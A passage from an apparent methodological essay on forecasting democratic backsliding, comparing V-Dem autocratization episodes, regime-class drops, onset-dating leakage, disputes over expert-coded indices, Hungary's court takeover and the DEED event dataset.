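|---|---|---|---|
| Maerz and colleagues | 1900–2019 | All that began in democracies | 96 |
| Williamson and colleagues, before filtering | 1900–2022 | All that began in democracies | 92 |
| Williamson and colleagues, after filtering | 1900–2022 | Executive aggrandizement lasting at least three years | 33 with a known outcome |

Williamson and colleagues selected cases of executive aggrandizement by keeping only episodes that lasted at least three years, showed evidence that the incumbent drove them, and did not open with an overt power grab. This removed 40 of the 75 episodes with a known outcome. They then dropped Moldova and Lesotho after studying both in detail, which left 28 breakdowns and five survivors. Another 17 episodes were still open, so the total is at most 50.

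van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, also arrives at 50 episodes of "incumbent-led autocratization", though the two sets need not contain the same cases. He matches each with similar countries that did not autocratize, in order to test which institutions protect a democracy. A matched sample suits that purpose, but its share of positive cases reflects the matching and not how often takeovers happen. A model trained on it would need recalibrating before anyone read its output as a probability. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025), in *How Autocratization Unfolds*, count 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022 in a study of how democracies decline, without limiting them to those led by incumbents. That is 29 fewer than Williamson and colleagues started with, although both studies use ERT and cover the same years.

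Williamson and colleagues' filter is too strict for a forecaster who wants to include self-coups as well as slow takeovers. They excluded eleven breakdowns that began with an interruption of the legislature or of executive elections, which they treat as a sign of a self-coup or another overt power grab. These include Armenia in 1994–1995, Belarus in 1995–1996 and Niger in 2009, all countries on Bermeo's list of executive coups. The three-year minimum also excludes Ukraine in 2010, the year Viktor Yanukovych became president. Lesotho's episode began with an attempted self-coup, so it should be included here, even though a study of aggrandizement has good reason to leave it out.

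The same list gives a rough upper limit for the broader label. Of the 37 breakdowns that Williamson and colleagues excluded, nine opened with a coup and five were German invasions in the two world wars, which leaves 23 to examine, or 24 with Lesotho. If all of these and all 17 open episodes qualified, the label would cover 74 episodes in 123 years. The true number is lower, since Malta, for instance, was still a British colony during its 1959 episode. Even so, the broader definition could add almost half as many cases as the strict one contains, a large gain when positive examples are this scarce.

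### Seizures that the label leaves out

A self-coup that fails quickly may hardly change a country's score. Typically, five or more experts judge each V-Dem indicator, and the scores describe the situation on December 31. If a president suspends parliament in March and is out of office by April, the experts may see a working democracy at the end of the year. A successful self-coup can cause a very large drop. Nord and colleagues list only six countries since 2000 with a larger one-year drop than the United States had in 2025 on the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the EDI with checks on the executive. Five of those drops followed military coups, and the other followed Tunisia's self-coup.

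An onset label also misses the attempts in South Korea and Peru, for two other reasons. South Korea's last autocratization episode ended in 2023, so President Yoon's declaration of martial law in December 2024 falls outside it, and the current data show no new onset. Pedro Castillo's attempt in December 2022 came after Peru's episode had begun, so the second step of the procedure removes that year. Discarding such years is a serious weakness, because a self-coup may be most likely when a country is already autocratizing. A forecaster interested in self-coups needs a separate label for countries already in an episode, drawn from an event list such as Goldsmith's.

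Small legal changes can also stay below the threshold. If the invented country had stopped at 0.71 in 2014, its total fall would have been 0.09 and every year would be coded zero. Users can lower the threshold in the code, but smaller falls are harder to distinguish from disagreement among experts. A sensible compromise is to keep 0.10 for the main label and repeat the analysis at 0.05 to see whether the same predictors still work.

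Restricting the target to democracies excludes 157 of the 253 autocratization episodes up to 2019, because those episodes began in autocracies. Including autocracies would only partly help. A country that scores below 0.10 on the EDI cannot fall by 0.10, so the index may not show a ruler taking power from fellow elites in a closed autocracy, as Xi Jinping did in China. Baturo and Tolstrup's events are a better target for such cases.

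### ERT onset compared with a drop in regime class

A simpler target is the adverse regime transition (ART), a drop of at least one RoW class from one year to the next. It needs no running total or waiting period, and each annual release can be used to score the previous year's forecasts, though later revisions may change the results. It also covers falls from electoral to closed autocracy, which the label for democracies excludes.

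The two targets can classify the same country differently. The decline from 0.80 to 0.69 is an ERT episode, but it leaves the country well above the 0.5 line for democracy, so it produces an ART only if the country also loses its status as a liberal democracy. A country that slips from 0.505 to 0.495 has an ART, even though a fall of 0.01 is much too small for an episode. Some ARTs will therefore result from measurement error. V-Dem publishes a version of the RoW classes that marks the uncertain cases, and forecasters can check whether a model still works without them.

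Unlike ART, ERT has a safeguard against brief crossings. In all five preempted breakdowns in the data to 2019, a democracy fell below the line and then recovered, so each would count as an ART. A country can also decline for a long time without an ART. Of the 16 countries that were already autocracies when their current decline began, ten were still in the same class in 2025. Eight of these were electoral autocracies, and the other two, Hong Kong and Kuwait, were already closed autocracies and had no lower class to enter.

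ARTs and ERT onsets also differ in timing. Hungary went from liberal democracy to electoral democracy and is now an electoral autocracy, which counts as two ARTs but a single ERT onset. A model that predicts the later ART may only be detecting a takeover that had been under way for years. Its forecast is useful for judging how bad things will get, but not as an early warning.

ARTs, like ERT episodes, are not classified by who is responsible, so a forecaster using this target also has to sort the cases by cause. Democracy Without Borders reports that in 2025 the United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy and Guinea-Bissau from electoral to closed autocracy. Each counts as one ART, although soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau that November.

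ERT onset is the better target for early warning of a takeover by an elected leader, because it marks the start of the decline and does not depend on how close the country was to a class boundary. ART is better suited to live forecasts that must be resolved within about a year, provided the forecaster presents them as forecasts of a change in regime class and not of a power grab.

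## Dating the start of a gradual power grab

Nobody can identify the onset of an autocratization episode in the year it happens, because the ERT rules date an episode from its first small fall but recognize it only once the total fall reaches 0.10. The ten countries that Nord and colleagues added to V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries in March 2026 show how long this can take. The United States and Kuwait first declined in 2024, Madagascar, Slovakia and Slovenia in 2023, Italy in 2022, the United Kingdom in 2021, Togo in 2017, Cambodia in 2016 and Croatia in 2013. (These dates are one year later than those in V-Dem's reports, which print the last year before the decline.) V-Dem (2025) had added ten other countries a year earlier, including Georgia and Tanzania. Across all twenty, the median gap between the first fall and the latest data in the report that added the country was three and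 a half years. The gap was two years or less for nine countries and six years or more for eight. Revised scores explain some of the longest gaps, since Cambodia and Croatia had been on the list before.

V-Dem flagged six of the ten 2026 additions in 2025, either on its watchlist or as "near misses" that were at least halfway to an episode. The United States and the United Kingdom were not among the six, although V-Dem had warned in a press release that gradual declines in several Western countries were starting to add up. Most of the 20 near misses V-Dem counted in 2025 were still unconfirmed in 2026.

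Because of these delays, counts for the most recent years are always too low. In March 2025 V-Dem listed two countries with an onset in 2024, Argentina and Guinea-Bissau, and a year later it listed four. The 2026 list has no onsets in 2025, but that will probably change. The number of countries counted as autocratizing in a given year also grows. For 2021, V-Dem (2024) counted 47, the 2025 report counted 48, and Nord and colleagues count 50. All three reports show a decline since 2021. Late confirmation must account for part of the decline, but probably not all of it, because if it did, the peak would have moved to a later year with each new report, and it has stayed at 2021.

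### Onset dates in successive reports

Confirmation doesn't settle the date, or even the existence of an episode.

| Country | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | No ongoing episode | Ongoing since 2018 | Ongoing since 2017 |
| United States | No ongoing episode | No ongoing episode | Ongoing since 2024 |
| Croatia | Ongoing | Ended in 2017 | Ongoing since 2013 |
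| Cambodia | Ongoing | Ended in 2019 | Ongoing since 2016 |
| Sierra Leone | No ongoing episode | Ongoing since 2023 | Below the threshold |

Thirty-four countries appear on both the 2025 and 2026 lists, and ten of them have a different onset year in the 2026 list. For seven of the ten, the onset moved by one year. Afghanistan's moved from 2016 to 2021, Haiti's from 2013 to 2020, and Nicaragua's from 2006 back to 1996.

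Changes of this size can put a different leader in office at the onset. Daniel Ortega has been Nicaragua's president since 2007. The old onset date was just before he returned to office, and the new one is eleven years before his return. Maerz and colleagues, using data to 2019, dated India's decline from 2002. The newer reports date it from 2009, five years before Narendra Modi became prime minister. A researcher who tests whether populist leaders start autocratization by recording who held office in the onset year would not count Modi under either date. Maerz and colleagues also listed a US episode as ongoing since 2015, but if the country recovered in between, that episode would be separate from the current one.

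### How future information gets into a model

Backdating causes what machine-learning researchers call leakage, in which a model is tested with information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. The invented country from the previous section scored 0.80 in 2010 and 0.69 in 2014, with an onset in 2011. Suppose a researcher tests how well a model would have forecast in early 2013, using data up to 2012. At that point the country's score had fallen by only 0.03, which would not have counted as an episode under the rules.

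If the researcher uses today's data, the training set has a one for 2009 and 2010 only because of what happened in 2013 and 2014. The model therefore learns from a case that no forecaster could have recognized in 2013. Today's data also exclude the country from 2011 on, but a forecaster in 2013 would have thought it was stable and would have had to assign it a probability. Predictors can also leak later information, as when a count of neighboring countries in an episode includes episodes that V-Dem confirmed years later. These problems can make a model look better than it would have been in live use.

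A fair test follows the calendar:

1. For each forecast date, take the V-Dem release that was available then, and run the ERT code on it to produce the labels, the sample and the predictors.
2. Leave the last few years out of the training data, because many of their zeros are provisional.
3. Score the forecasts against a later release, chosen in advance.

The first step is practical because V-Dem numbers its releases. V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the 2026 dataset as v16, with a permanent identifier. Old releases go back only to the mid-2010s, so for earlier test years a researcher can cut today's scores off at the forecast date and rerun the code. This removes the backdating but not the later revisions to the scores.

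In the second step, leaving out the last four years of data would still leave many false zeros in the training set, because only twelve of the twenty countries added in 2025 and 2026 had a gap of four years or less. A longer cutoff would remove more false zeros but would also discard recent cases, which are probably the most similar to future ones.

Using the old release also deals with a subtler leak, since recent events can influence experts' ratings of earlier years. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, tested for this using the timestamps on V-Dem's expert ratings. Dramatic events shortly before the coding shifted the ratings, mainly on closely related variables, but the effect was small. Economic predictors also need to come from old releases, because the World Bank revises past figures and sometimes adds or drops whole series.

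### A trigger smaller than the measurement error

V-Dem publishes an uncertainty interval around each country's score, because experts disagree and some are more reliable than others. A yearly change of 0.01 is usually well inside that interval. Requiring a total decline of 0.10 helps prevent false episodes, but it protects much less against false start dates. Once a decline is large enough to count, its first fall of 0.01 sets the start date, whether or not that fall was real.

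Suppose a country's true score is flat and the measured yearly change has a standard error of 0.01. The measured score would fall by 0.01 or more in about one year in six, or about three years in ten if the standard error were 0.02. The rule that keeps an episode open for up to five years without a further fall makes this worse. If the invented country had slipped from 0.81 to 0.80 in 2007 because of noise and then stayed at 0.80 until 2010, its onset would be 2007 instead of 2011. Small revisions to old scores could produce jumps like Nicaragua's in the same way.

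A forecaster can treat the onset as a range of years by simulating many versions of a country's scores from within the uncertainty intervals, running the ERT rules on each and recording how often each year is the onset. The simulated scores should reflect the likely correlation between errors in neighboring years. A forecaster can also date the onset to the first year whose interval lies wholly below the interval from before the decline. That date is more certain but comes later, which makes it less useful for early warning.

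Some doubt would remain even with better measurement. In Turkey, for example, a historian could defend any of three dates for the start of the decline. Maerz and colleagues date it from 2007, but they also cite evidence that the governing AKP was intimidating journalists soon after it won its majority in 2002, and they regard the crackdown on the 2013 Gezi Park protests as a clear indication of autocratization.

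V-Dem's yearly scores describe the end of December and appear the following March, so if a leader starts dismantling checks on executive power in January, the first score to reflect it arrives about 14 months later. Yearly data also do not show the order of events within a year. Kuwait's emir dissolved the National Assembly and suspended it indefinitely in 2024, the year of the country's onset. A model that uses Kuwait's 2024 protest or censorship figures as predictors may be using consequences of the suspension to predict it.

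### Disagreement between measures

ERT is one of many ways to turn scores into episodes. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes* (Pelke and Croissant, 2021) compares 26 measures for 1900 to 2019, built from Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem scores, and finds "major inconsistencies" between them. It recommends V-Dem's electoral or liberal democracy index, because both are fine-grained and let researchers test for measurement noise. It also recommends a threshold of 10 percent of the scale, which ERT's main threshold matches, and repeating any analysis with other thresholds.

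Measures can differ even on the end of a democracy, which should be easier to date than the start of its decline. Maerz and colleagues identified 65 episodes of democratic breakdown. The dataset by Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato shows a breakdown during only 26 of them, and the dataset by José Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland shows one during 11, though it covers only 1946 to 2008. A predictor that works with one measure therefore needs testing on at least one other.

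### Is there a reliable first sign?

If power grabs always began with the same institution, forecasters could watch that institution and focus less on the overall score. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) looked for a consistent order in which institutions decline, using 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. It used 31 V-Dem indicators of what holds a government to account, in three groups: other state institutions, such as courts and parliaments ("horizontal" accountability); the media and civil society ("diagonal"); and elections and parties ("vertical").

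Sato and colleagues found that horizontal accountability tends to decline first, then diagonal, and finally vertical. Following the political scientist Juan Linz, they had expected the media and civil society to decline first. In a 2025 revision with 63 episodes up to 2022, they report the same order, whether or not democracy survived.

The order of decline varies by country and period. The 2022 analysis found that in countries with long democratic experience, the media and civil society tend to decline earlier and horizontal accountability later. Since 1994, horizontal and vertical accountability have tended to decline earlier than before, and diagonal accountability later.

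The method can mistake an indicator that started low for one that declined early, which matters for early warning. It puts the indicators on a common scale from 0 to 4 and compares them in pairs. If one is higher than the other in more than half of the distinct combinations of scores observed, the researchers infer that the higher one declines later. But if parliamentary oversight stays at 2 throughout while the quality of elections slips from 4 to 3, the method ranks oversight as the earlier decliner, although it never declined. The finding is therefore better evidence about which institutions are weakest during an episode than about which one weakens first.

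Sato and colleagues also suggested in 2022 that an early loss of executive oversight, of parliament's power to investigate or of the election authority's independence typically leads to breakdown. That adds little to a forecast, because 62 of the 69 episodes ended in breakdown anyway, and the seven that didn't are too few to show much about which early signs are dangerous.

*Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* (Wunsch and Blanchard, 2022) finds less uniformity among countries that became democratic in the wave that began in Portugal in 1974. It applies sequence analysis, which groups countries by the path they follow over time, to V-Dem data on safeguards against executive expansion. The backsliding countries followed several paths, which differed in shape, depth and how soon after democratization they began.

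The countries on the 2026 list also declined in different ways. Of the 44 autocratizing countries, 32 had substantially more government censorship of the media than at the start of their episode and 30 had more repression of civil society, but only 19 had weaker oversight of the executive. This contrast may be smaller among democracies, because the 44 include countries that were already autocracies, where parliaments probably had less oversight to lose. The newest cases also differ. In the United States, legislative constraints on the president were the worst-affected aspect of democracy in 2025, falling by a third that year, while the electoral aspects held steady. In the United Kingdom, most of the fall came from a decline in freedom of expression and the media.

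No single indicator is a reliable first sign of a gradual power grab. The best-supported pattern is that elections tend to decline last, so a forecaster who waits for evidence of a rigged vote will usually be late. Declines in parliamentary oversight, media freedom and civil society are all worth including as predictors. Oversight needs its own data series because the EDI doesn't cover it, and an onset date based on the EDI can fall after the first damage to parliament or the courts.

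### Fast and slow episodes

The speed of a decline determines how much time a warning would leave. In *Disruption or Erosion?*, Walz sorted 94 episodes of democratic regression since 1900 by duration. He calls the 69 episodes (73 percent) that lasted five years or less disruption and the 25 that lasted longer erosion. He tried cutoffs from one to ten years and found that five gave the most uniform rates of decline within each group, although the rates still varied widely. He also gives a strategic reason for the cutoff, which is that a leader can either change the rules quickly enough that no fair election intervenes or move slowly enough that voters and the opposition find it hard to identify the threat.

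Walz concludes that slow erosion has joined fast disruption since 1989 without replacing it. More than half of the fast episodes that ended in a change of regime began after the Cold War. Lührmann and Lindberg's finding that gradual erosion has dominated since 1994 is not directly comparable, because they classified episodes by method and Walz by length. A leader who dismantles a democracy by legal means in four years counts as gradual in their classification and fast in Walz's.

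Walz's "fast" and "slow" categories also depend on the onset date, which is uncertain. The invented country's decline from 2011 to 2014 is fast, but if a spurious fall in 2007 were taken as its start, it would last eight years and count as slow. Using these categories as predictors is another way to leak future information into a model, because nobody knows an episode's length until it ends. A forecaster can instead use the size of the declines so far, as they appeared in the data available at the time.

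## Legal power grabs and what democracy indices register

The start of a power grab is hardest to date when a leader acts lawfully, because each step can resemble a rule in an established democracy. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) uses its title phrase for practices that protect incumbents from defeat by using the kinds of laws and courts that democracies also have. The term describes a government's practices, whatever its regime type, and Varol also applies it to parts of American history. Varol argues that foreign governments and campaign groups made open repression more damaging for leaders after the Cold War, so leaders turned to methods that are harder to condemn. Open repression can also backfire. When Turkey's government seized a book about Islamist influence in the police before publication, more than 100,000 people downloaded it in one day.

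Libel suits attract less attention and can do more damage. Singapore bars people with undischarged bankruptcies from public office, and between 1971 and 1993 eleven opposition leaders became ineligible by declaring bankruptcy after being sued. Many democracies also bar bankrupt people from office, and in several, politicians can sue about as easily as in Singapore. In the American South, officials had sued media outlets and civil rights leaders for a combined $388 million by 1964, when the Supreme Court made such suits much harder to win.

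Electoral rules can have a similar effect. Turkey required a party to win 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. In 2002 nearly half of all votes went to parties that fell short, and Erdoğan's AKP took 64 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. The rule dated from the early 1980s, long before the AKP existed, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 2008. An observer who looks only for new laws will miss how an old one can help entrench a party.

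Audits are also hard to classify, because governments audit many organizations for ordinary reasons. After Russia passed a law in 2012 requiring politically active groups with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents", the authorities audited Memorial, Amnesty International and other prominent organizations. A leader who controls the tax office can use audits against businesses and opposition politicians in the same way.

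Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, is more concerned with new laws and constitutions. The political scientist Javier Corrales first used the title phrase for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, and Scheppele applies it to elected leaders who use their mandate to remove checks on their power by legal means. They often copy a rule from a respected democracy but leave out whatever made it safe there. Germany, for instance, lets electoral districts be up to 15 percent above or below the average size, so a vote in the smallest district can count for about a third more than one in the largest. This does little harm in Germany because the overall distribution of seats follows each party's national vote. Without that correction, a leader who also gerrymanders the districts, as American parties do, can steal an election.

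Comparing each rule with foreign examples therefore gives false reassurance. Scheppele's first warning sign is a sustained attack on several institutions meant to check the leader, even if each change is legal. This sign is useful but doesn't perfectly predict where a country will end up. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa gave up an attempt to extend his time in office, and in Poland, protests led the president to veto two of three bills on the courts in 2017.

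### Hungary, step by step

Hungary is Scheppele's main case. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote. Amending the constitution required only a single two-thirds vote in the only chamber, so Fidesz could change any law in the country. Scheppele adds in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* (2023) that the separation of powers in single-chamber systems depends mostly on the courts, which makes them an obvious target.

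Orbán made the constitutional court one of his first targets, but it took him three years to gain control of it. His government added judges and let the court hear complaints from individuals, which was expected to bring many new cases. Critics therefore could not easily tell whether he was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. The governing party passed a new constitution with only its own votes. The government then lowered the retirement age for judges. Because the most senior judges ran the lower courts, this opened up nearly half of the court presidencies.

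Other early laws attacked the independence of the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission. Loyalists took over these bodies, often for terms longer than a normal government's. Before the 2014 election, Fidesz redrew the districts and rewrote the voting rules. Nearly half a million people lost the right to vote, and half a million others joined the rolls. Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote, and international monitors concluded that it had an undue advantage.

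How much of this an index picks up depends on what it measures. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng defend an index they built from facts that anyone can check, as an alternative to V-Dem's expert ratings. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) lists the index's 12 indicators, which include the share of adults who can vote, incumbents' share of votes and seats, whether incumbents lose, how long they have been in office, and formal rules on term limits, succession and dismissal. The table matches the Hungarian steps to both approaches. The matches are interpretations of what each measure covers, not published scores for Hungary.

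| Step in Hungary | Closest part of V-Dem's data | Little and Meng's indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2010: Fidesz wins two-thirds of the seats | Clean elections, in the EDI | Mixed: the old incumbents lost, but the new ones have a huge majority |
| The constitutional court gets more judges and more cases | Checks on the executive, outside the EDI | None |
| A new constitution passes with one party's votes | Checks on the executive, outside the EDI | None, unless it changes term limits, succession or dismissal |
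| Senior judges have to retire early | Checks on the executive, outside the EDI | None |
| Loyalists run the media and election authorities | Freedom of expression and clean elections, in the EDI | Possibly election violations |
| 2014: Fidesz keeps two-thirds of the seats under its own rules | Clean elections, in the EDI | Top mark for legislative competition |

Hungary gets the top mark in the last row because any country receives it when several parties win seats and the largest holds less than 75 percent of them. Fidesz was below that level after both elections. The EDI does not cover three of the six steps, so an onset date based on it alone could be too late for Hungary.

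Before Hungary's election of April 12, 2026, the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) thought that the center-right opposition party Tisza had the best chance in a generation of defeating Fidesz. Even so, its *Democracy Index 2025* predicted that Fidesz would "eke out some kind of a win", perhaps with help from a far-right party. The vote came too late to affect the EIU's or V-Dem's scores for 2025, and V-Dem's first scores to cover it are due in spring 2027.

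Orbán's appointments to long terms also make any recovery harder to measure. An index based on election results improves as soon as an incumbent loses, but judges and regulators with long terms can stay in office after the government that appointed them loses power. A new government without a two-thirds majority may be unable to change the constitution they work under.

### Have the experts become too gloomy?

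Little and Meng's main finding is that measures of electoral competition, and many other countable indicators, did not decline in the decade they studied. They also compared the global averages of three indices on a common scale from about 1980 to 2020. The V-Dem and Freedom House averages fell modestly in recent years, while the average of Little and Meng's own index stayed almost flat and dipped slightly at the end. They suggest that countable facts may miss the aspects of democracy that are getting worse, or that experts may have become harsher judges, perhaps because the media now cover democratic decline so heavily. They accept that both explanations may be partly true.

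Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, looked for signs of growing pessimism among its experts. Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100, whereas widespread pessimism should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. One-year changes have also not become more alike across countries, though they should have if a shared mood were driving them.

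Another test was whether growing pessimism had led experts to lower their old ratings, which they can revise when they add a new year. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases on the 23 expert-coded indicators that go into the EDI. Fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any score, and those who did had not systematically lowered them.

Knutsen and colleagues also looked at disagreement between experts. They found no systematic pattern in disagreement about election boycotts, which are easy to observe. Experts disagreed more about whether elections were free and fair in recent years and in less democratic countries. Knutsen and colleagues regard disagreement as only a weak signal of bias, but it suggests that the ratings are least reliable for these cases, which matter most to forecasters.

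Little and Meng reply, with some justification, that none of these tests directly examines the bias they have in mind, which changes over time. The results make it unlikely that experts became uniformly stricter across countries. A bias that affected only countries with alarming headlines would be harder to detect, because it would change ratings differently in different countries and could influence new ratings without prompting anyone to revise old ones. V-Dem's statistical model gives less weight to experts whose ratings diverge from their colleagues', but Knutsen and colleagues concede that it probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on one country became stricter together. Somewhat reassuringly, Weidmann finds that dramatic recent events have only a small effect on ratings.

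The countable indicators have serious problems of their own. On Little and Meng's index, China has a perfect score every year from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. This is because only four of the 12 indicators have data for China, and all four are easy to satisfy. China's score dropped to 0.75 in 2018 because Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms. Turkey's best score is for 1980, the year of a military coup. Among countries with an EDI of 0.4 or more, the correlation between the two indices is 0.16.

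Little and Meng answer that they never intended the index to score individual countries and had warned against using it that way. They also don't claim that experts have misjudged any particular country. This is a reasonable defense of a study of global averages, although Knutsen and colleagues question how indicators that work poorly for single countries can produce a valid global trend. Either way, the index can't replace the EDI in forecasting, because a forecast needs a label for each country and year.

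Missing data could also make the index understate backsliding. Eleven percent of its country-years lack at least half of the indicators, and Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more often missing where the EDI was falling. But their check uses the EDI as the standard, so it would be much less persuasive to someone who already suspects that the EDI overstates backsliding.

A third group, Weitzel and colleagues, tried to combine the two approaches by predicting expert scores from observable facts. According to Little and Meng, the resulting global trend is almost identical to the flat one. Weitzel and colleagues still described it as evidence of backsliding, though they acknowledged that the changes were tiny and well within the margin of error. Because their method relies on how facts and expert scores were related in the past, it may miss a new tactic for legal takeovers that leaves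 those facts unchanged, as Hungary's court reforms would.

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. V-Dem's own data also show elections declining least often, and the media and civil society among the areas declining most often. Little and Meng have few or no observable measures of those areas, so their evidence can't settle whether the losses are real. But they reasonably ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in office longer on average. One possibility they suggest is that voters are punishing attempts at aggrandizement. If so, a forecaster should expect more attempts than lasting takeovers, and should predict the two separately.

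### Two verdicts on 2025

V-Dem and the EIU published very different headlines in the spring of 2026. Nord and colleagues at V-Dem reported that democracy for the average person, a measure that weights countries by population, was back to its 1978 level. With all countries weighted equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10 percent below its 2012 peak. The decline since that peak has been statistically significant since 2020, but the margin of error reflects disagreement among experts, so it would not reveal a bias they all shared.

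The EIU said that global democracy had stabilized after eight years of decline, with the United States as the "glaring exception". Its index scores 167 countries from 0 to 10. BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides in EIU democracy ranking* (2026) reports that the global average rose to 5.19 from 5.17, which The Independent's *Only 25 countries in the world are fully functioning democracies* describes as the lowest on record. Almost three-quarters of countries improved or stayed the same. Five of the seven countries that changed regime class moved up.

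Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different time periods. The EIU compared 2025 with 2024, while V-Dem's list of 44 autocratizing countries includes declines that began years ago. Even the EIU's figures imply that a little over 40 countries got worse in 2025 alone. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) found that more than half of countries had declined on at least one key aspect of democracy over five years, although that measure doesn't subtract improvements on other aspects.

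Some of the disagreement between the indices is real. Argentina's EIU score rose by 0.38 points in 2025, one of the five largest improvements, while Nord and colleagues name it as one of the countries contributing to Latin America's decline. V-Dem recently added Italy and the United Kingdom to its list of declining countries. In the EIU's index, only two of 21 western European countries declined, and one was Sweden, so at most one of Italy and the United Kingdom can have declined.

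Nord and colleagues and the EIU both report that democracy declined in the United States, but they disagree about how much. Nord and colleagues rank the fall among the largest one-year declines in any country since 2000. The EIU lowered the country's score by 0.2 points to 7.65, a smaller drop than in India, the Philippines, Georgia, Pakistan, Nepal or Guinea-Bissau. The EIU says the courts limited the damage, and it still classifies the country as a "flawed democracy", as it has since 2016.

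The EIU's index covers political participation, political culture and the functioning of government as well as elections and civil liberties. Denmark rose from seventh to third place largely because the public had more confidence in its government after a dispute with the United States over Greenland. Romania became a "flawed democracy" again because of high turnout, even though the EIU had earlier questioned the fairness of its elections. Such changes may matter for democracy, but they are weak evidence of whether a leader is escaping checks on their power. V-Dem's separate scores for courts, parliament and the media are better for forecasting executive aggrandizement.

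### What each error would do to a forecast

Suppose a leader begins taking over the courts in 2010, but the index does not start to fall until 2013. The onset label described earlier marks the two years before a decline, so it would mark 2011 and 2012 as positive instead of 2008 and 2009. A model trained on this label would learn to treat weakened courts as a predictor of a takeover, when they are already part of one. It could score well in a test and still give its warnings after the takeover had begun. A model that correctly warned of the takeover in 2009 would be penalized for a false alarm.

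A downward bias in an index would produce false onsets. If experts became slightly stricter each year, lowering a stable democracy's EDI by 0.01 each time, the ERT rules would record an episode after ten years and date it from the first year. A smaller bias could turn a real decline of 0.07 into a measured decline of 0.10, which is enough to count as an episode.

The effect on the probabilities could be large because onsets are so rare. If 1,000 country-years contained 20 real onsets and pessimistic ratings added 10 false ones, the apparent base rate would be 3 percent instead of 2, and a model that matched it perfectly would overstate the risk by half. Testing the model on later years would not reveal the problem if the same bias affected those labels too. If experts were especially harsh on leaders with a bad reputation, the model would also overestimate how strongly that reputation predicts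 an onset.

Errors from late ratings and overly pessimistic ratings can also cancel out in the base rate. If the index missed 10 of the 20 real onsets and added 10 false ones, the base rate would be correct, but half of the positive labels would be wrong.

Lateness seems a greater danger than pessimism for a label built on the EDI, because Hungary's government acted against the courts early and tests for pessimism have so far found little evidence of it. Using V-Dem's scores for courts and parliament alongside the EDI to date declines would reduce the delay. The best check for pessimism is to compare the model's forecasts with records of specific events and to see whether its ranking of countries changes much when disputed cases such as Argentina are left out.

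## Event records of court-packing, media capture and term-limit evasion

Event records can date steps such as Hungary's early retirement of judges, whether or not any index changed that year. The Democratic Erosion Consortium, a network of universities, keeps a public record of such steps called the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED). The consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) reports 23,421 events in 156 countries from 2000 to 2023, in 76 categories. The consortium's codebook, *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025), gives slightly lower totals of 22,507 events and 152 countries, so users should report the count in the file they downloaded.

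DEED has four types of event:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Often comes before erosion | In 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil threatens to answer a Supreme Court investigation outside the limits of the constitution |
| Symptom | Is erosion in itself | In 2011 Viktor Orbán's party replaces Hungary's constitution |
| Resistance | Counteracts erosion | A court or legislature checks the executive |
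| Destabilizing event | Weakens an autocratic regime | Soldiers attempt a coup against an autocrat |

Verbal threats against judges count as a precursor, while packing a court counts as a symptom because it changes the institution. Media bias is also a precursor. Repressing the media, putting it under state control and relaxing term limits are all symptoms.

Coders read narrative accounts of a country and turn each incident into a row with a date, type, category, description and source. The accounts are either case studies that students write to a template during a semester-long course or the annual reports of Freedom House, the US group that rates countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Version 7 also records an actor and a target for each event, so a forecaster can pick out the steps a head of state took.

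The number of rows is a poor measure of democratic erosion. The dataset averages about six events per country per year, so the presence of an event means little by itself. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) warn that a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest each count as one event, and that a low-quality democracy can keep producing events without getting any worse.

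### Do precursors come first?

"Precursor" refers to the type of event, regardless of when it happens, so a president's insults to judges still count as a precursor if they come after the court has been packed. The categories also change between versions. A coup in a democracy used to be a precursor and is now a symptom, while no-confidence votes have changed from symptoms to precursors.

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Capstone Report* (2019) tested the "precursor" label on an early version of the data covering 66 countries. It checked whether a symptom of any kind was more likely in a given year if a precursor had occurred that year or in the previous two, controlling for national income and the initial level of democracy. Extremist or populist parties and state violence both raised the likelihood of a symptom. Tighter control of civil society also raised it, but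 the evidence was less certain.

This is weak support for a forecast. A precursor in December could be counted as predicting a symptom that had appeared the previous January, and nobody checked the results against later years. The test also tried 25 kinds of precursor at once, so one or two could have appeared significant by chance. Media bias was an unreliable signal. In the 11 countries where governments had exploited a crisis, it was the only significant predictor in one type of regression but was not significant in another.

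The report also describes its coefficient of about 0.5 on state violence as half an extra symptom for each incident, which seems to be a misreading. Coefficients in that type of regression are normally on a logarithmic scale, where 0.5 means about 65 percent more symptoms for each incident.

### Turkey and Brazil

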